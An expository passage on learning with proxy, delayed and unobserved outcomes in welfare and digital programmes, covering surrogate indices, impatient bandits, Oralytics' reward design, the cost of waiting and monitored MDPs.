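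**Comparability** means that people with the same early measurements and characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both data sets. Athey and colleagues use clicks on advertisements to show how this can fail. If the older records come from informative advertisements, people who click often go on to buy. A clickbait advertisement also gets clicks, but from people with no interest in the product, so an index learned from the old clicks predicts sales that never happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error.

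When either assumption fails, the formula still gives the effect on the predicted outcome, but this may differ from the effect on the real one. Researchers cannot detect any difference from the two data sets, because neither contains both the action and the outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant for cases where an unrecorded factor interferes.

### Evidence from job training and Netflix

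Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. They treated the Riverside trial, with 5,445 people, as if its long-run outcomes were still missing. They used data on 13,725 people from three other sites as the older records, ignoring who had received the programme. The outcome was the average employment rate over nine years, or 36 quarters. The actual gain in the Riverside trial was 6.4 percentage points.

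| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far (points) | Surrogate index estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, and the gain in employment was large at first and then faded. With six quarters of data, a planner who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the nine-year effect by more than 80%, while the index came very close. With only one quarter of data, however, the index was further off than the raw effect. A planner using the index in practice would have seen the estimate rise from quarter to quarter without knowing when to stop waiting for more data.

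Athey and colleagues used the same data to check the assumptions. With six quarters of surrogates, they found no sign that the programme affected employment by another route, but they rejected comparability. The index therefore gave a good answer even though one of its assumptions was false. They also calculated which effects would remain possible if they dropped one assumption at a time. Without surrogacy, the effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 points, and without comparability, anywhere from −7.6 to +19.4. Both ranges include zero, so neither shows whether the programme helped.

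A larger evaluation comes from Netflix, which tests changes to its service on randomly chosen members. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 1,098 versions from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The long-term outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The index predicted it from the first 14 days of the same measure, using a linear regression trained either on the members' own data from before the test or on a similar test. For each version, they compared the statistical conclusions from the index and from the full 63 days.

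The index agreed with the full data about 95% of the time, and following it would never have meant launching a version that the full data showed to be significantly harmful. But 79% of the versions had no significant effect at 63 days, so a rule that always gave "no significant effect" would have agreed 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no significant effect for about 86.5% of versions, so it must have disagreed with the full data on at least 7.5% of them, which is more than the 5% or so that the agreement rate implies.

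The results for launches are more informative. Of the versions that qualified for launch on the index, 79% also passed at 63 days. The index identified 65% of all the versions that passed at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more tests would make up for the missed successes, and shorter tests leave room for up to four times as many tests. A health programme that is choosing one calling policy for the year can't make up for a missed success by running more tests.

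Both evaluations also use early measurements of the outcome itself. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, and the first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average. The evaluations give good reason to trust early employment as a guide to later employment in similar programmes. Using listening as a proxy for health is a bigger step because they are different quantities, and the evidence for it has to come from data on health behaviour, such as ARMMAN's survey.

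### From one treatment to a policy

A proxy that passes in a trial may still fail when software uses it to choose who gets help. Suppose researchers running a trial phone women at random, and half of the women are like Chitra and half are like Divya. A call adds 0.2 weeks of listening for Chitra, and each added week improves her health by 2 units. A call adds 0.5 weeks for Divya, but each added week lowers her health by 0.2 units because she skips clinic visits.

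On average, a call in the trial adds 0.35 weeks of listening and 0.15 units of health, so listening looks like a sound proxy for health. A policy that ranks women by predicted gain in listening will call women like Divya, for whom each call adds 0.5 weeks of listening but reduces health by 0.1 units. Using the trial's average ratio of health gain to listening gain, the programme would have expected each of these calls to add 0.21 units of health.

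The policy can do worse than calling at random even if it harms no one. In the earlier example, calling Bina improved health, but by less than picking at random between her and Asha would have on average. The trial measured how much listening improved health, averaged over everyone the calls affected, but the policy picks the women whose listening changes most when they are called. The trial average doesn't show whether listening improves these women's health as much.

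A prediction of the outcome is safer than a raw proxy for choosing people, since it can give the same early result a different value for different people. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) checked such choices against revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on a surrogate index detectably beat the status quo, while one trained on the first one to six months of revenue did not. The index policy also did about as well as a policy trained on actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

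The surrogate index has its own weakness when a policy pursues it. Leave characteristics aside and suppose that surrogacy holds but comparability does not. The error in the estimated effect is then

$$\sum_m \left[\mu_{\text{records}}(m) - \mu_{\text{trial}}(m)\right]\left[P(m \mid A=1) - P(m \mid A=0)\right]$$

The first bracket is the prediction error for people with early result $m$, and the second is how much the action changes the share of people who have that result. Athey and colleagues point out that a failure of comparability matters little if the treatment barely changes the surrogates. A policy that targets people whose surrogates it can change a lot makes the second bracket larger, so the same prediction errors matter more.

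How a programme moves the proxy can also break the proxy's link to the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues report an example that one of their participants called "metric gaming". In past experiments, engagement at 7 days may correlate with engagement at 60 days. If a company then sends a notification every seventh day, it raises the 7-day figure without giving people any new reason to stay.

Finally, a policy can still affect the outcome after the surrogate is measured. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme case of two policies that lead through the same states until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other nothing, so no earlier measurement could distinguish them. In the phone programme, eight weeks of steady listening may predict a healthy birth partly because staff would phone a woman who later stopped.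 Under a new policy without that later call, the same eight weeks would be a worse predictor. Ordinary surrogacy would require the prediction to hold whatever the programme did afterwards. To evaluate policies on past records, Nam and colleagues require only that the old and new policies lead to the same expected future reward after the same early history.

### Checks before a proxy becomes the reward

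Past trials that recorded both the proxy and the outcome can show whether decisions based on the proxy would have led to good outcomes. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) uses 123 Netflix tests to compare the returns from launching changes under an old proxy and a new one. The tests were chosen for their similarity to those the new proxy would inform.

Chance can make a proxy look better than it is in such comparisons. If the treated group happens to contain more healthy, motivated women, it will do better on both listening and health, and the proxy will seem to work even if the calls did nothing. To prevent this, Sigerson and colleagues describe splitting each trial at random and measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other. One or two trials are enough to test a proxy already chosen, but learning the weights of a surrogate index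 from trials alone requires at least as many trials as the index has components. A programme with no long trial cannot validate its proxy and should plan such a trial.

The next step is to check the proxy within subgroups. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable an existing proxy is and finds the segments where it fails. For allocation, the most important subgroup is the one the software would choose. Evaluators can rank the women in a past trial by their predicted gain in listening, then compare the health of called and uncalled women near the top. This comparison would have revealed the problem with Divya, which the trial average hid.

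The top group may be very small. In a trial of 4,000 women split evenly between calls and no calls, the top 3% is 120 women, or 60 on each side. If about half of them achieve a yes-or-no outcome, the margin of error on the difference between the two sides is roughly 18 percentage points. Using the top quarter reduces it to about 6 points, but includes many women whom the programme would never call.

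The next step is to check whether the action also affects the outcome directly, without going through the proxy. Health workers can say what else happens on a call besides encouragement to listen. The trial data can provide a test, using a regression of the outcome on the proxy, the women's characteristics and an indicator for the call. If the proxy captures the whole effect, the coefficient on the call should be close to zero. Its margin of error also needs to be small enough to rule out a direct effect that matters.

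A large coefficient shows that the proxy has failed, but not why. In the surrogate paradox example, called listeners do 2.4 units worse than uncalled listeners. Calls have no direct effect on health in that example, but they bring in a different kind of listener. When the cause is a difference between women, the programme needs to record that difference and value listening accordingly. If calls do affect health directly, the programme can add a measurement of that path, such as clinic visits.

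The last check is whether the relationship between the proxy and the outcome holds over time. Sigerson and colleagues' experts considered reversals of sign rare, but more common in certain cases, including changes to content quality. When Facebook removed some quality controls from the feeds of a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years. A proxy measured at one month would have made the change look beneficial. The outcome should therefore be measured at more than one date if the budget allows.

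A validation can also go out of date as the treatment changes. A programme can check for this by continuing to assign a small share of its calls at random and following those women, along with similar women who got no call, through to the health outcome. If listening stops predicting the effect on health, the reward needs to change.

A proxy that fails these checks can still be useful if the programme also measures the outcome. *SLOACI* (Fan, Wang and Wei, 2025) uses early signals that merely correlate with the outcome to make estimates more precise, but does not substitute those signals for the outcome. *Impatient Bandits* likewise treats early engagement as an imperfect indicator of the later reward.

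## Learning while outcomes are still on their way

A programme that measures its welfare outcome can use that outcome as the reward, but it has to keep choosing whom to help while the results of earlier choices are still months away. Better forecasts help when only the record of an outcome is late. If the effect itself takes time to appear, the reward or the model has to include it, or the learning algorithm won't account for it.

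### What a late record costs

Suppose an employment office sends each new jobseeker to one of $n$ courses and learns the result $d$ days later. *Impatient Bandits* gives an upper limit on the average regret per person after $T$ days, for the case where nothing observed earlier helps to predict the result. Leaving out a small rounding term, it is

$$\frac{d}{T}\, s\sqrt{2\ln n} \;+\; 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2n\ln n}{Tm}}$$

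Here $m$ is the number of people who arrive each day, $s$ is the standard deviation of the courses' true average results, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual results around a course's average. The limit applies to Thompson sampling, a bandit method explained below.

The part with $\sigma$ comes from chance variation between people, and it is about 3.2 times smaller in an office with ten times as many jobseekers. The part with $d$ does not contain $m$, so a bigger programme gets no results sooner and makes more decisions before the first result arrives. With 100 jobseekers a day and a 60-day delay, 6,000 people have started a course by then.

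The loss from delay shrinks as $T$ grows, so delay matters less for a website that runs for years. With four courses and a 60-day delay, this loss is about $0.27s$ after one year and $0.03s$ after ten.

The planner has a harder problem if the state itself arrives late. Suppose the phone programme found out whether a woman was listening only 26 weeks afterwards. It would know her state half a year ago and the 26 decisions since then to call her or not. State augmentation works here too, as it does for actions that take effect late, but with two original states and two actions the number of augmented states is

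$$2 \times 2^{26} = 134{,}217{,}728$$

That is for one woman in the simplest possible model, and each of those states needs its own action values. Following 639 women for 26 weeks gives 16,614 weekly observations.

Scarcity helps a little, because 18 calls a week for 639 women gives the average woman only 0.73 calls in 26 weeks, so most of the 134 million histories will never occur. If the programme never called anyone more than twice in that time, 704 augmented states would remain. That is still 352 times the original number, and adding a third state or another action would increase it further. Forecasting the missing information is usually more practical than listing every history that might have produced it.

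### Forecasting the reward from partial results

Spotify faced this problem with new podcasts. It wanted to recommend shows that people would still be listening to two months later, so its reward was the number of days, out of 60, on which a person listened to the show. A show was no longer new by the time Spotify had that number. The method in *Impatient Bandits* uses each day's listening data as it arrives.

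It begins with a prior, a statement of what to expect from a new show before anyone has heard it. The team took 200 older shows with complete records and calculated each show's average listening on every one of the 60 days. The mean of these curves is the forecast for a new show. Their covariance $\Sigma$ describes how shows differ, including how strongly a good second day goes with a good fiftieth. A separate covariance $V$ describes how individual listeners differ from their show's average. In symbols, a show $a$ has an unknown average curve $\theta_a$, and a listener $u$ has a personal curve $Y_u$:

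$$\theta_a \sim N(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad Y_u \mid \theta_a \sim N(\theta_a, V)$$

Each new day of data then updates the forecast by Bayes' rule. An invented example from job training illustrates this with two measurements instead of 60. In past courses, an average of 30% of participants had a job after one month and 40% after six months. Each rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across courses, and the correlation between them is 0.8. In a new course with 200 participants, 38% have a job after one month.

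The month-one rate is 8 points above average, but some of that is probably luck, because with 200 people chance alone gives the rate a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Allowing for this and for the imperfect correlation, the forecast for month six, which nobody has reached yet, rises from 40% to 44.5%, and its standard deviation falls from 5 points to 3.7.

The last step is Thompson sampling, which sets how often to try an option whose value is uncertain. For each person, the algorithm draws one random value from the current forecast for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. The chance of picking an option therefore equals the current probability that it is the best one. Suppose the office already has a course with a known six-month rate of 45%. The new course would have received 16% of the jobseekers before any results, and it receives 45% of them after the month-one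 results. The six-month results will change that share again.

This last correction is the main difference from the surrogate index, which relies on the prediction throughout. With the correction, a misleading early signal does damage only until the real outcomes arrive, which can take a long time.

Early data help more when they predict final outcomes well. *Impatient Bandits* proves an upper limit on regret equal to the limit under full delay multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. If many people have an early result and nobody has a final one, the factor is $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between early and final averages across options. A correlation of 0.95 cuts the limit by 69%, one of 0.8 by 40%, and one of 0.5 by 13%. A planner can estimate $\rho$ from old records before building anything, but the records must cover more than one course, because data on individuals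 within a single course do not show the correlation across courses.

#### Simulations and a live test

The team first ran simulations based on real listening records, with 200 shows to choose from. The comparison included one algorithm that waited 60 days for the full reward and another that used a simple proxy, whether the person came back on the second day. The proxy algorithm lost reward at much the same pace throughout because it had settled on the wrong target. The waiting algorithm did about as badly until day 60 and then improved. The algorithm that used partial results did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one that saw all 60 days at once.

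Another simulation always had 60 shows, and each day a new one replaced the oldest. Waiting for full results was useless because a show's first complete results arrived at about the time the show left. Over 340 days, the method that used partial results had less than half the regret of either alternative. Programmes that often change what they offer, such as training schemes with new courses every term, face a similar problem.

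The method's good performance depended on the prior. When the researchers replaced it with one that treated the 60 days as unrelated, the method did no better than waiting. This is expected, because under such a prior a show's second day carries no information about its thirtieth. A welfare programme may not have records of 200 comparable courses, and if its new course works in a new way, the old courses may not predict its results well.

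Spotify also ran a two-month live test on hundreds of millions of users. Both groups saw shows ranked by predicted long-term listening. The control group's predictions used only data from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, while the other group's also used partial results from more recent listeners. For recently released shows, using partial results raised listening over the following 60 days by more than 50% per recommendation shown. Across all shows, the number of days on which people listened rose by 7%, but slightly fewer people tried a recommended show, so an algorithm rewarded for first listens would have received a lower reward.

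The live system ranked shows by their average forecast and did not experiment on purpose, so the test gives strong evidence for forecasting from partial results but none about Thompson sampling. The test also measured listening, which is itself the goal for Spotify but not for the phone programme.

### Job-search help in Jordan

In *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (2024), Caria, Gordon, Kasy and colleagues used an adaptive method with 1,663 Syrian refugees and 2,107 Jordanians who were looking for work. Each person received a small cash grant, information, psychological support or, in the comparison group, nothing. The researchers measured employment at about six weeks, two months and four months.

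They assigned people by a "tempered" form of Thompson sampling. Ordinary Thompson sampling soon stops using an option that looks bad, which leaves too few people on it to measure its effect. The tempered version sets the probability of option $a$ at

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr(a \text{ is best}) + \frac{\varepsilon}{4}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for instance, at least 5% of participants get each option, however poor its early results. Some people therefore get an option that the researchers already think is worse for them, but the researchers can still estimate each option's effect. The method also made separate estimates for different groups of jobseekers, using results from each group to inform the estimates for the others.

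Caria and colleagues used employment at six weeks to decide which kind of help to assign. All three kinds had small average effects at that point, but the researchers estimate that giving different people different help raised employment by about 1 percentage point, or 20%. At four months, the cash grant had a sizeable effect on employment and earnings among the Syrians.

The most important benefit therefore appeared after week six, the date the algorithm was optimising for. A small early gain was followed by a large one, whereas in the Californian GAIN programme a large early gain in employment faded. Because the early gain was small, an algorithm that uses only six-week outcomes has little basis for giving cash to more people. If it had used four-month outcomes instead, it would have assigned everyone who joined in the first four months without any feedback. The researchers also could not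 have forecast month four from week six, as Spotify did for its podcasts, without older data on similar grants that covered both dates.

Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis reanalysed the data in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (October 2026) to estimate how much better the best available targeting rule is than a simple baseline, such as choosing at random. This is hard to estimate from an adaptive experiment, because earlier results influence how later participants are assigned, and options that look poor get few people. The original analysis also assumed a single best rule, an assumption that fails if, for example, some people would do equally well with any kind of help.

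Whitehouse and colleagues avoid the assumption by repeatedly learning a rule from the people who have already taken part and testing it on the next ones. They give more weight to people who got a rarely assigned option, which corrects for the uneven assignment. The new estimates are generally more conservative than the original ones, but they confirm that personalised assignment improved employment among the Syrians. This strengthens the case for targeting in that group but does not settle which date the algorithm should have aimed at.

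### When the effect is late

In Jordan, researchers saw the late benefit because they went back and asked. Another difficulty arises when an algorithm makes two decisions a day about the same person, because today's action can make tomorrow's less effective. Oralytics is a phone app for people at risk of dental disease. It works with an electric toothbrush that records brushing, and twice a day an algorithm decides whether to send the user an encouraging prompt. A prompt may improve tonight's brushing, but someone who gets one every morning and evening may stop reading them.

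#### A reward with a burden cost

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, explain how they dealt with this. Their measure of brushing quality is

$$Q_t = \min(B_t - P_t,\ 180)$$

where $B_t$ is the time spent brushing, in seconds, and $P_t$ is the time spent pressing too hard. The cap at 180 means that the algorithm gains nothing by getting people to brush for more than three minutes. The algorithm does not maximise $Q_t$ directly. Its reward is $R_t = Q_t - C_t$, where $C_t$ is a cost for burdening the user:

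$$C_t = A_t\left(\xi_1\,\mathbf{1}[\bar B_t > 111]\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A_t > 0.5] + \xi_2\,\mathbf{1}[\bar A_t > 0.8]\right)$$

$A_t$ is 1 if the app sends a prompt and 0 if it does not, so the penalty can apply only when the app sends one. $\bar B_t$ is the person's average brushing quality over the past week, and $\bar A_t$ is the share of recent decisions that led to a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent days. The penalty applies when $\bar A_t$ is above about 80%, or about 50% for good brushers, because the team expected prompts to annoy good brushers sooner.

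The team planned to set both $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ to 100. Prompting a person who averages 120 seconds and has had prompts 60% of the time would then carry a 100-point penalty. A prompt would have to add 100 seconds of good brushing to be worth sending, which is close to a ban on prompting that person.

The cost takes the place of the future term in the Bellman equation. In a full MDP, sending a prompt in state $s$ is right when

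$$r(s,1) - r(s,0) > \gamma\left(\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,0] - \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,1]\right)$$

The left side is today's gain in brushing, and the right side is the brushing lost on later days because of the prompt. The training planner who keeps a place free for someone needier follows a rule of the same form. A contextual bandit sets the right side to zero, so it would send a prompt whenever doing so increased brushing today. Trella and colleagues use the cost term to replace that zero with a rough guess at the later loss.

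The team could have tried to learn the right side from data, but each person would provide data on only 140 decisions in 70 days, and brushing is very irregular. In the earlier data sets, people skipped between 38% and 48% of brushing sessions. A full MDP would also need many more parameters to estimate how prompts change a person's future state. The team also wanted an algorithm simple enough to run unattended, because changing it halfway through a clinical trial would make the result hard to interpret.

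These seem good reasons, but the most important part of the model still depends on expert judgement. If people tire after three prompts a week, or never tire, the algorithm cannot detect this and adjust the penalty for prompting.

The team tested the idea on simulated users. In every version of the simulation, the reward without any cost led to the worst brushing, even though it counted only brushing. The most direct reward is therefore not always the best one for a simple learner. But the simulated users tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds in the cost formula. The real data behind the simulation came from 13 people who had never received a prompt, so the data couldn't show whether prompts tire anyone. The simulation shows that the cost works if the experts are right about tiredness.

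#### What the trial found

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024, with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the 72 whose data the system saved correctly. The algorithm used a form of Thompson sampling. Every Sunday it updated one model for all participants, because there was too little data to fit one for each. In simulations based on the trial, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 with separate models, a very small difference.

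The main question was whether the algorithm had learned when prompts help. Random choices can produce convincing trends in a chart of its estimates over time, even if it has learned nothing. So for each situation of interest, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that made no difference in that situation, and compared the results with those of the real trial.

| Time of day | Recent brushing quality | Recent prompts | Opened the app the day before | What the algorithm seemed to learn | Likely to be chance? |
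|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | A prompt helps | No |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | A prompt doesn't help | No |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | A prompt helps | Yes |

The first two rows make sense because people who brush badly and have had few prompts have more to gain than people who brush well and already use the app. "Helps" means an increase in the reward after subtracting the penalty for burden, so these estimates mix the effect on brushing with the experts' assumptions about tiredness. They also cover only the situations that the team chose to highlight out of 16.

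Evidence that the algorithm learned something does not establish that the patients benefited, and Trella and colleagues leave the effect on brushing to a separate, preplanned analysis. The trial's primary aim, according to its registration, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)*, is to find out whether a prompt improves brushing soon afterwards. Randomising each prompt is a good way to test this.

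The trial is a much weaker way to find out whether ten weeks of prompts wear people out. It had one arm, and every participant received the intervention (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024), so there was no group with a different policy, or with no prompts, to compare them with over the whole period. The trial also couldn't measure the welfare outcome, because dental disease takes longer than 70 days to develop.

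A more basic problem was that prompts often arrived after people had brushed. The app timed its prompts by the brushing hours that participants gave before the trial, and it never updated those hours. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6% of them, the participant had brushed before the prompt arrived.

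A prompt sent after someone has finished brushing cannot improve that brushing, but the algorithm still recorded the brushing score as following the prompt, which would make prompts look less useful than they are. The share of late prompts also varied a lot between people. With one shared model, someone whose prompts always came late would pull down the estimate for others with similar habits whose prompts came on time. None of the five features the algorithm used to judge a prompt's benefit could show that this was happening.

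Gullapalli and colleagues propose learning each person's brushing times from toothbrush data and adjusting the timing of prompts accordingly. A randomised trial of this version is under way. They describe its early results as consistent with their earlier tests, in which adaptive timing put more prompts shortly before brushing.

### Acting early or waiting

All of these methods treat the decision date as fixed, but a planner can often wait, watch people for longer and then help those who turn out to need it most. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe argue in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) that waiting does not always lead to a better use of scarce places, even though more data should improve predictions.

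In this model, people differ in their risk of some bad event, such as losing their home. A planner learns more about each person's risk by observing them over time, but some people suffer the event before the planner helps them. In an invented example, a city has 100 tenants in difficulty and can give ten of them lasting protection from eviction. Twenty have a 30% chance of eviction each month, and the other 80 have a 2% chance. The city wants to prevent as many evictions as it can over six months. Each month it waits improves its predictions, so more of the ten places go to high-risk tenants, as long as enough of those tenants have not yet been evicted.

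| Months waited | High-risk tenants still housed | Places that go to them | Evictions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.7 |

Waiting two months prevents slightly more evictions than acting at once. After three months the city can identify every high-risk tenant who is still housed, but it prevents fewer evictions than if it had acted at once on predictions that were right half the time. If the city judged its predictions only by their accuracy, it would wait the full three months and prevent the fewest evictions.

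Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe also show that the planner's ranking of people can get worse over time even while the prediction for each person gets better. The people at highest risk are the easiest to tell apart from the rest, and they are also the first to leave the pool. Those who remain are more alike, so ranking them correctly takes more precision. They identify inequality between people as a driving factor, so waiting can do the most harm where a few people carry most of the risk.

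A real planner would not know the monthly risks in advance, but old records usually show how quickly people drop out or come to harm, which gives a rough limit on how long to wait. If ARMMAN collected twelve weeks of listening data on each woman before deciding whether to call her, it would have excellent data on the women who stayed, but about a fifth of those who enrolled would already have dropped out.

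## Learning when the outcome must be measured or is never seen

Waiting helps only when the outcome will become known without anyone measuring it. If nobody interviews a new mother, the programme will never learn whether she took her iron tablets. It therefore has to decide whose outcomes are worth paying to measure, and it needs a rule for people whose outcomes it will never know.

### A hidden state or a hidden reward

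In a partially observable Markov decision problem, or POMDP, the agent cannot see the state, only signals that depend on it. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of women at some stage of pregnancy are anaemic, and that anaemic women miss 60% of their weekly messages while other women miss 30%. If a woman misses this week's message, the probability that she is anaemic becomes

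$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{1}{3}$$

If she misses next week's as well, it rises to one half. A planner can treat the belief as the state of an ordinary MDP, because it contains everything in her history that helps predict the hidden state. Planning with beliefs is harder, because even with two hidden states the belief can take any value between 0 and 1.

In a monitored MDP, the agent sees the state, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether it sees the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the monitor its own states and actions. In a health programme, the monitor's state might be whether an interviewer is free, and its action whether to send her to ask about a baby's recovery. The agent receives either the true reward $r_t$ or the symbol $\bot$, which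 means the reward is hidden. Its goal is still to maximise the sum of the true rewards, including those it does not see, less any cost of monitoring.

How long a programme must keep measuring depends on whether the reward or the state is hidden. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* that an agent has less need to measure a hidden reward as it learns the average reward of each action. It may always need to measure a hidden state, because people keep changing. An employment office that has interviewed 2,000 former trainees knows roughly what a course is worth and can stop interviewing. A nurse who wants to know whether a patient is anaemic this month has to test that patient again, however many patients she has tested before.

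Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested three ways of handling missing rewards with a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 whenever it checks its reward. When missing rewards were filled in with zero, the robot checked at every step, probably because watering seemed to earn nothing when the reward was unseen. When the missing cases were dropped, it checked whenever it watered. A third version learned to predict the reward from the steps where it had checked, and used the predictions everywhere else. It soon stopped checking and still watered the plants well.

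If an employment office recorded "no job" for every trainee it failed to trace, it would make the same mistake as the robot that filled in zeros. It would come to favour courses whose graduates are easy to trace.

### Why optimism fails

Many learning algorithms explore by optimism. They start with a high estimate for every untried action and take the action with the highest estimate. If the reward is lower than estimated, the estimate falls and the algorithm tries something else. This works only if the algorithm observes the reward.

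Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, illustrate the failure with an agent in a corridor. A small coin lies near the agent at the left end, and a large coin lies far away at the right end. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be valuable, so it takes the nearer one and doesn't press the button, which seems to add nothing but the penalty. Because it sees no reward, its estimate stays high, and it keeps going left without ever finding out that the other coin is worth more.

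Thompson sampling can fail in the same way. It picks one plausible version of the world at a time and acts as if that version were true, so if measuring is a waste in every such version, it never measures. A programme that used either kind of algorithm to maximise health, with a penalty for each interview, could end up conducting no interviews.

Parisi and colleagues' solution is to choose what to explore without using estimated rewards at all. The algorithm counts how often it has taken each action in each state and finds the pair with the lowest count, $N_{\min}$. At time $t$ it explores if

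$$\frac{\log t}{N_{\min}} > \bar\beta$$

where $\bar\beta$ is a threshold that the designer sets. Otherwise it takes the action it currently thinks best. With $\bar\beta = 1$, it wants about 7 visits to every pair by step 1,000 and about 14 by step 1,000,000, so it explores less and less. To reach the rarest pair quickly, it learns a separate set of values that reward it only for arriving there. The agent can always see whether it has arrived, so hidden rewards cannot mislead this part of the learning.

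Parisi and colleagues prove that the algorithm eventually acts optimally if it can reach every pair from every other, if each reward is visible under some circumstances, and if the monitor never shows a false number. In simulated grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, it was the only method tested that found the best policy in nearly every run. But the algorithm tries everything, including harmful actions, so a simulated agent may walk into a toxic cloud seven times to confirm that it is toxic. A programme cannot withhold care from sick babies to complete its counts, so in practice staff would have to rule out such actions beforehand.

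The 2025 algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues goes back to optimism but limits it. It adds a bonus to each estimated reward that shrinks with experience:

$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N_{\text{seen}}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{seen}}$ counts only the times the agent saw the reward. If a reward is never visible, this count stays at zero and the bonus never shrinks, so the agent would keep pursuing that reward forever. The algorithm therefore assigns the lowest possible value to any reward the agent has not yet seen.

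That assumption alone would make the agent give up on rewards that are merely hard to observe. The algorithm therefore ignores the task in some episodes and only tries to observe rewards it has never observed. After $n$ failed attempts, it puts an upper limit of $1 - e^{-c/n}$ on the chance that the next attempt will succeed, where the constant $c$ sets how cautious the algorithm is. With $c = 3$, the limit is 26% after 10 failures and 3% after 100, so the agent gradually stops trying.

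Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps on which this algorithm can fall short of its target by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|\,H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H$ is the longest possible episode, and $\rho$ is the smallest chance of seeing any reward that can be seen at all. If the programme obtains only one outcome in 20, the limit is 20 times as high as with complete records. The formula is no guide to how long a programme must run, because at $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ alone is 10 billion. Still, Kazemipour and colleagues show in a simpler setting that no method can do essentially better than $1/\rho$.

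In tests on 48 simulated problems, the 2025 algorithm did better than the 2024 one on 43 and about equally well on the rest. In one problem, it needed about 30% fewer steps when the researchers specified in advance how the monitor worked. Programmes often have this information, such as which clinics keep records and roughly how many people answer a survey.

### What can be promised without ever seeing the outcome

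If some reward can never be seen, no algorithm can be sure of finding the best policy. Kazemipour and colleagues use a weaker target. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all reward functions that agree on every reward that can be seen, and let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ if $r$ is the true one. The minimax-optimal policy is

$$\pi_{\downarrow} = \arg\max_\pi\, \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} J_r(\pi)$$

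The minimax policy has the best worst-case outcome. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but nobody ever sees which. The policy always takes the gold, even if going left would lead to the treasure.

In an allocation problem, assuming the worst about unrecorded outcomes can favour or exclude people, depending on which of their outcomes go unrecorded. Suppose four families would each do well with probability 0.8 if a caseworker visited and 0.6 if not, and every unrecorded outcome counts as 0, the worst possible.

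| Outcomes that the programme can record | Assumed result with a visit | Assumed result without a visit | Apparent gain from a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Only after a visit | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only without a visit | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true gain is 0.2 for every family. Under a worst-case rule, a home-visiting programme that loses touch with the families it turns away would give priority to those it expects to lose touch with, which may be a reasonable precaution. But it would never visit a family that is likely to move away after a visit, even though that family would benefit just as much. Before using such a rule, a programme should check whose outcomes are missing and under which action.

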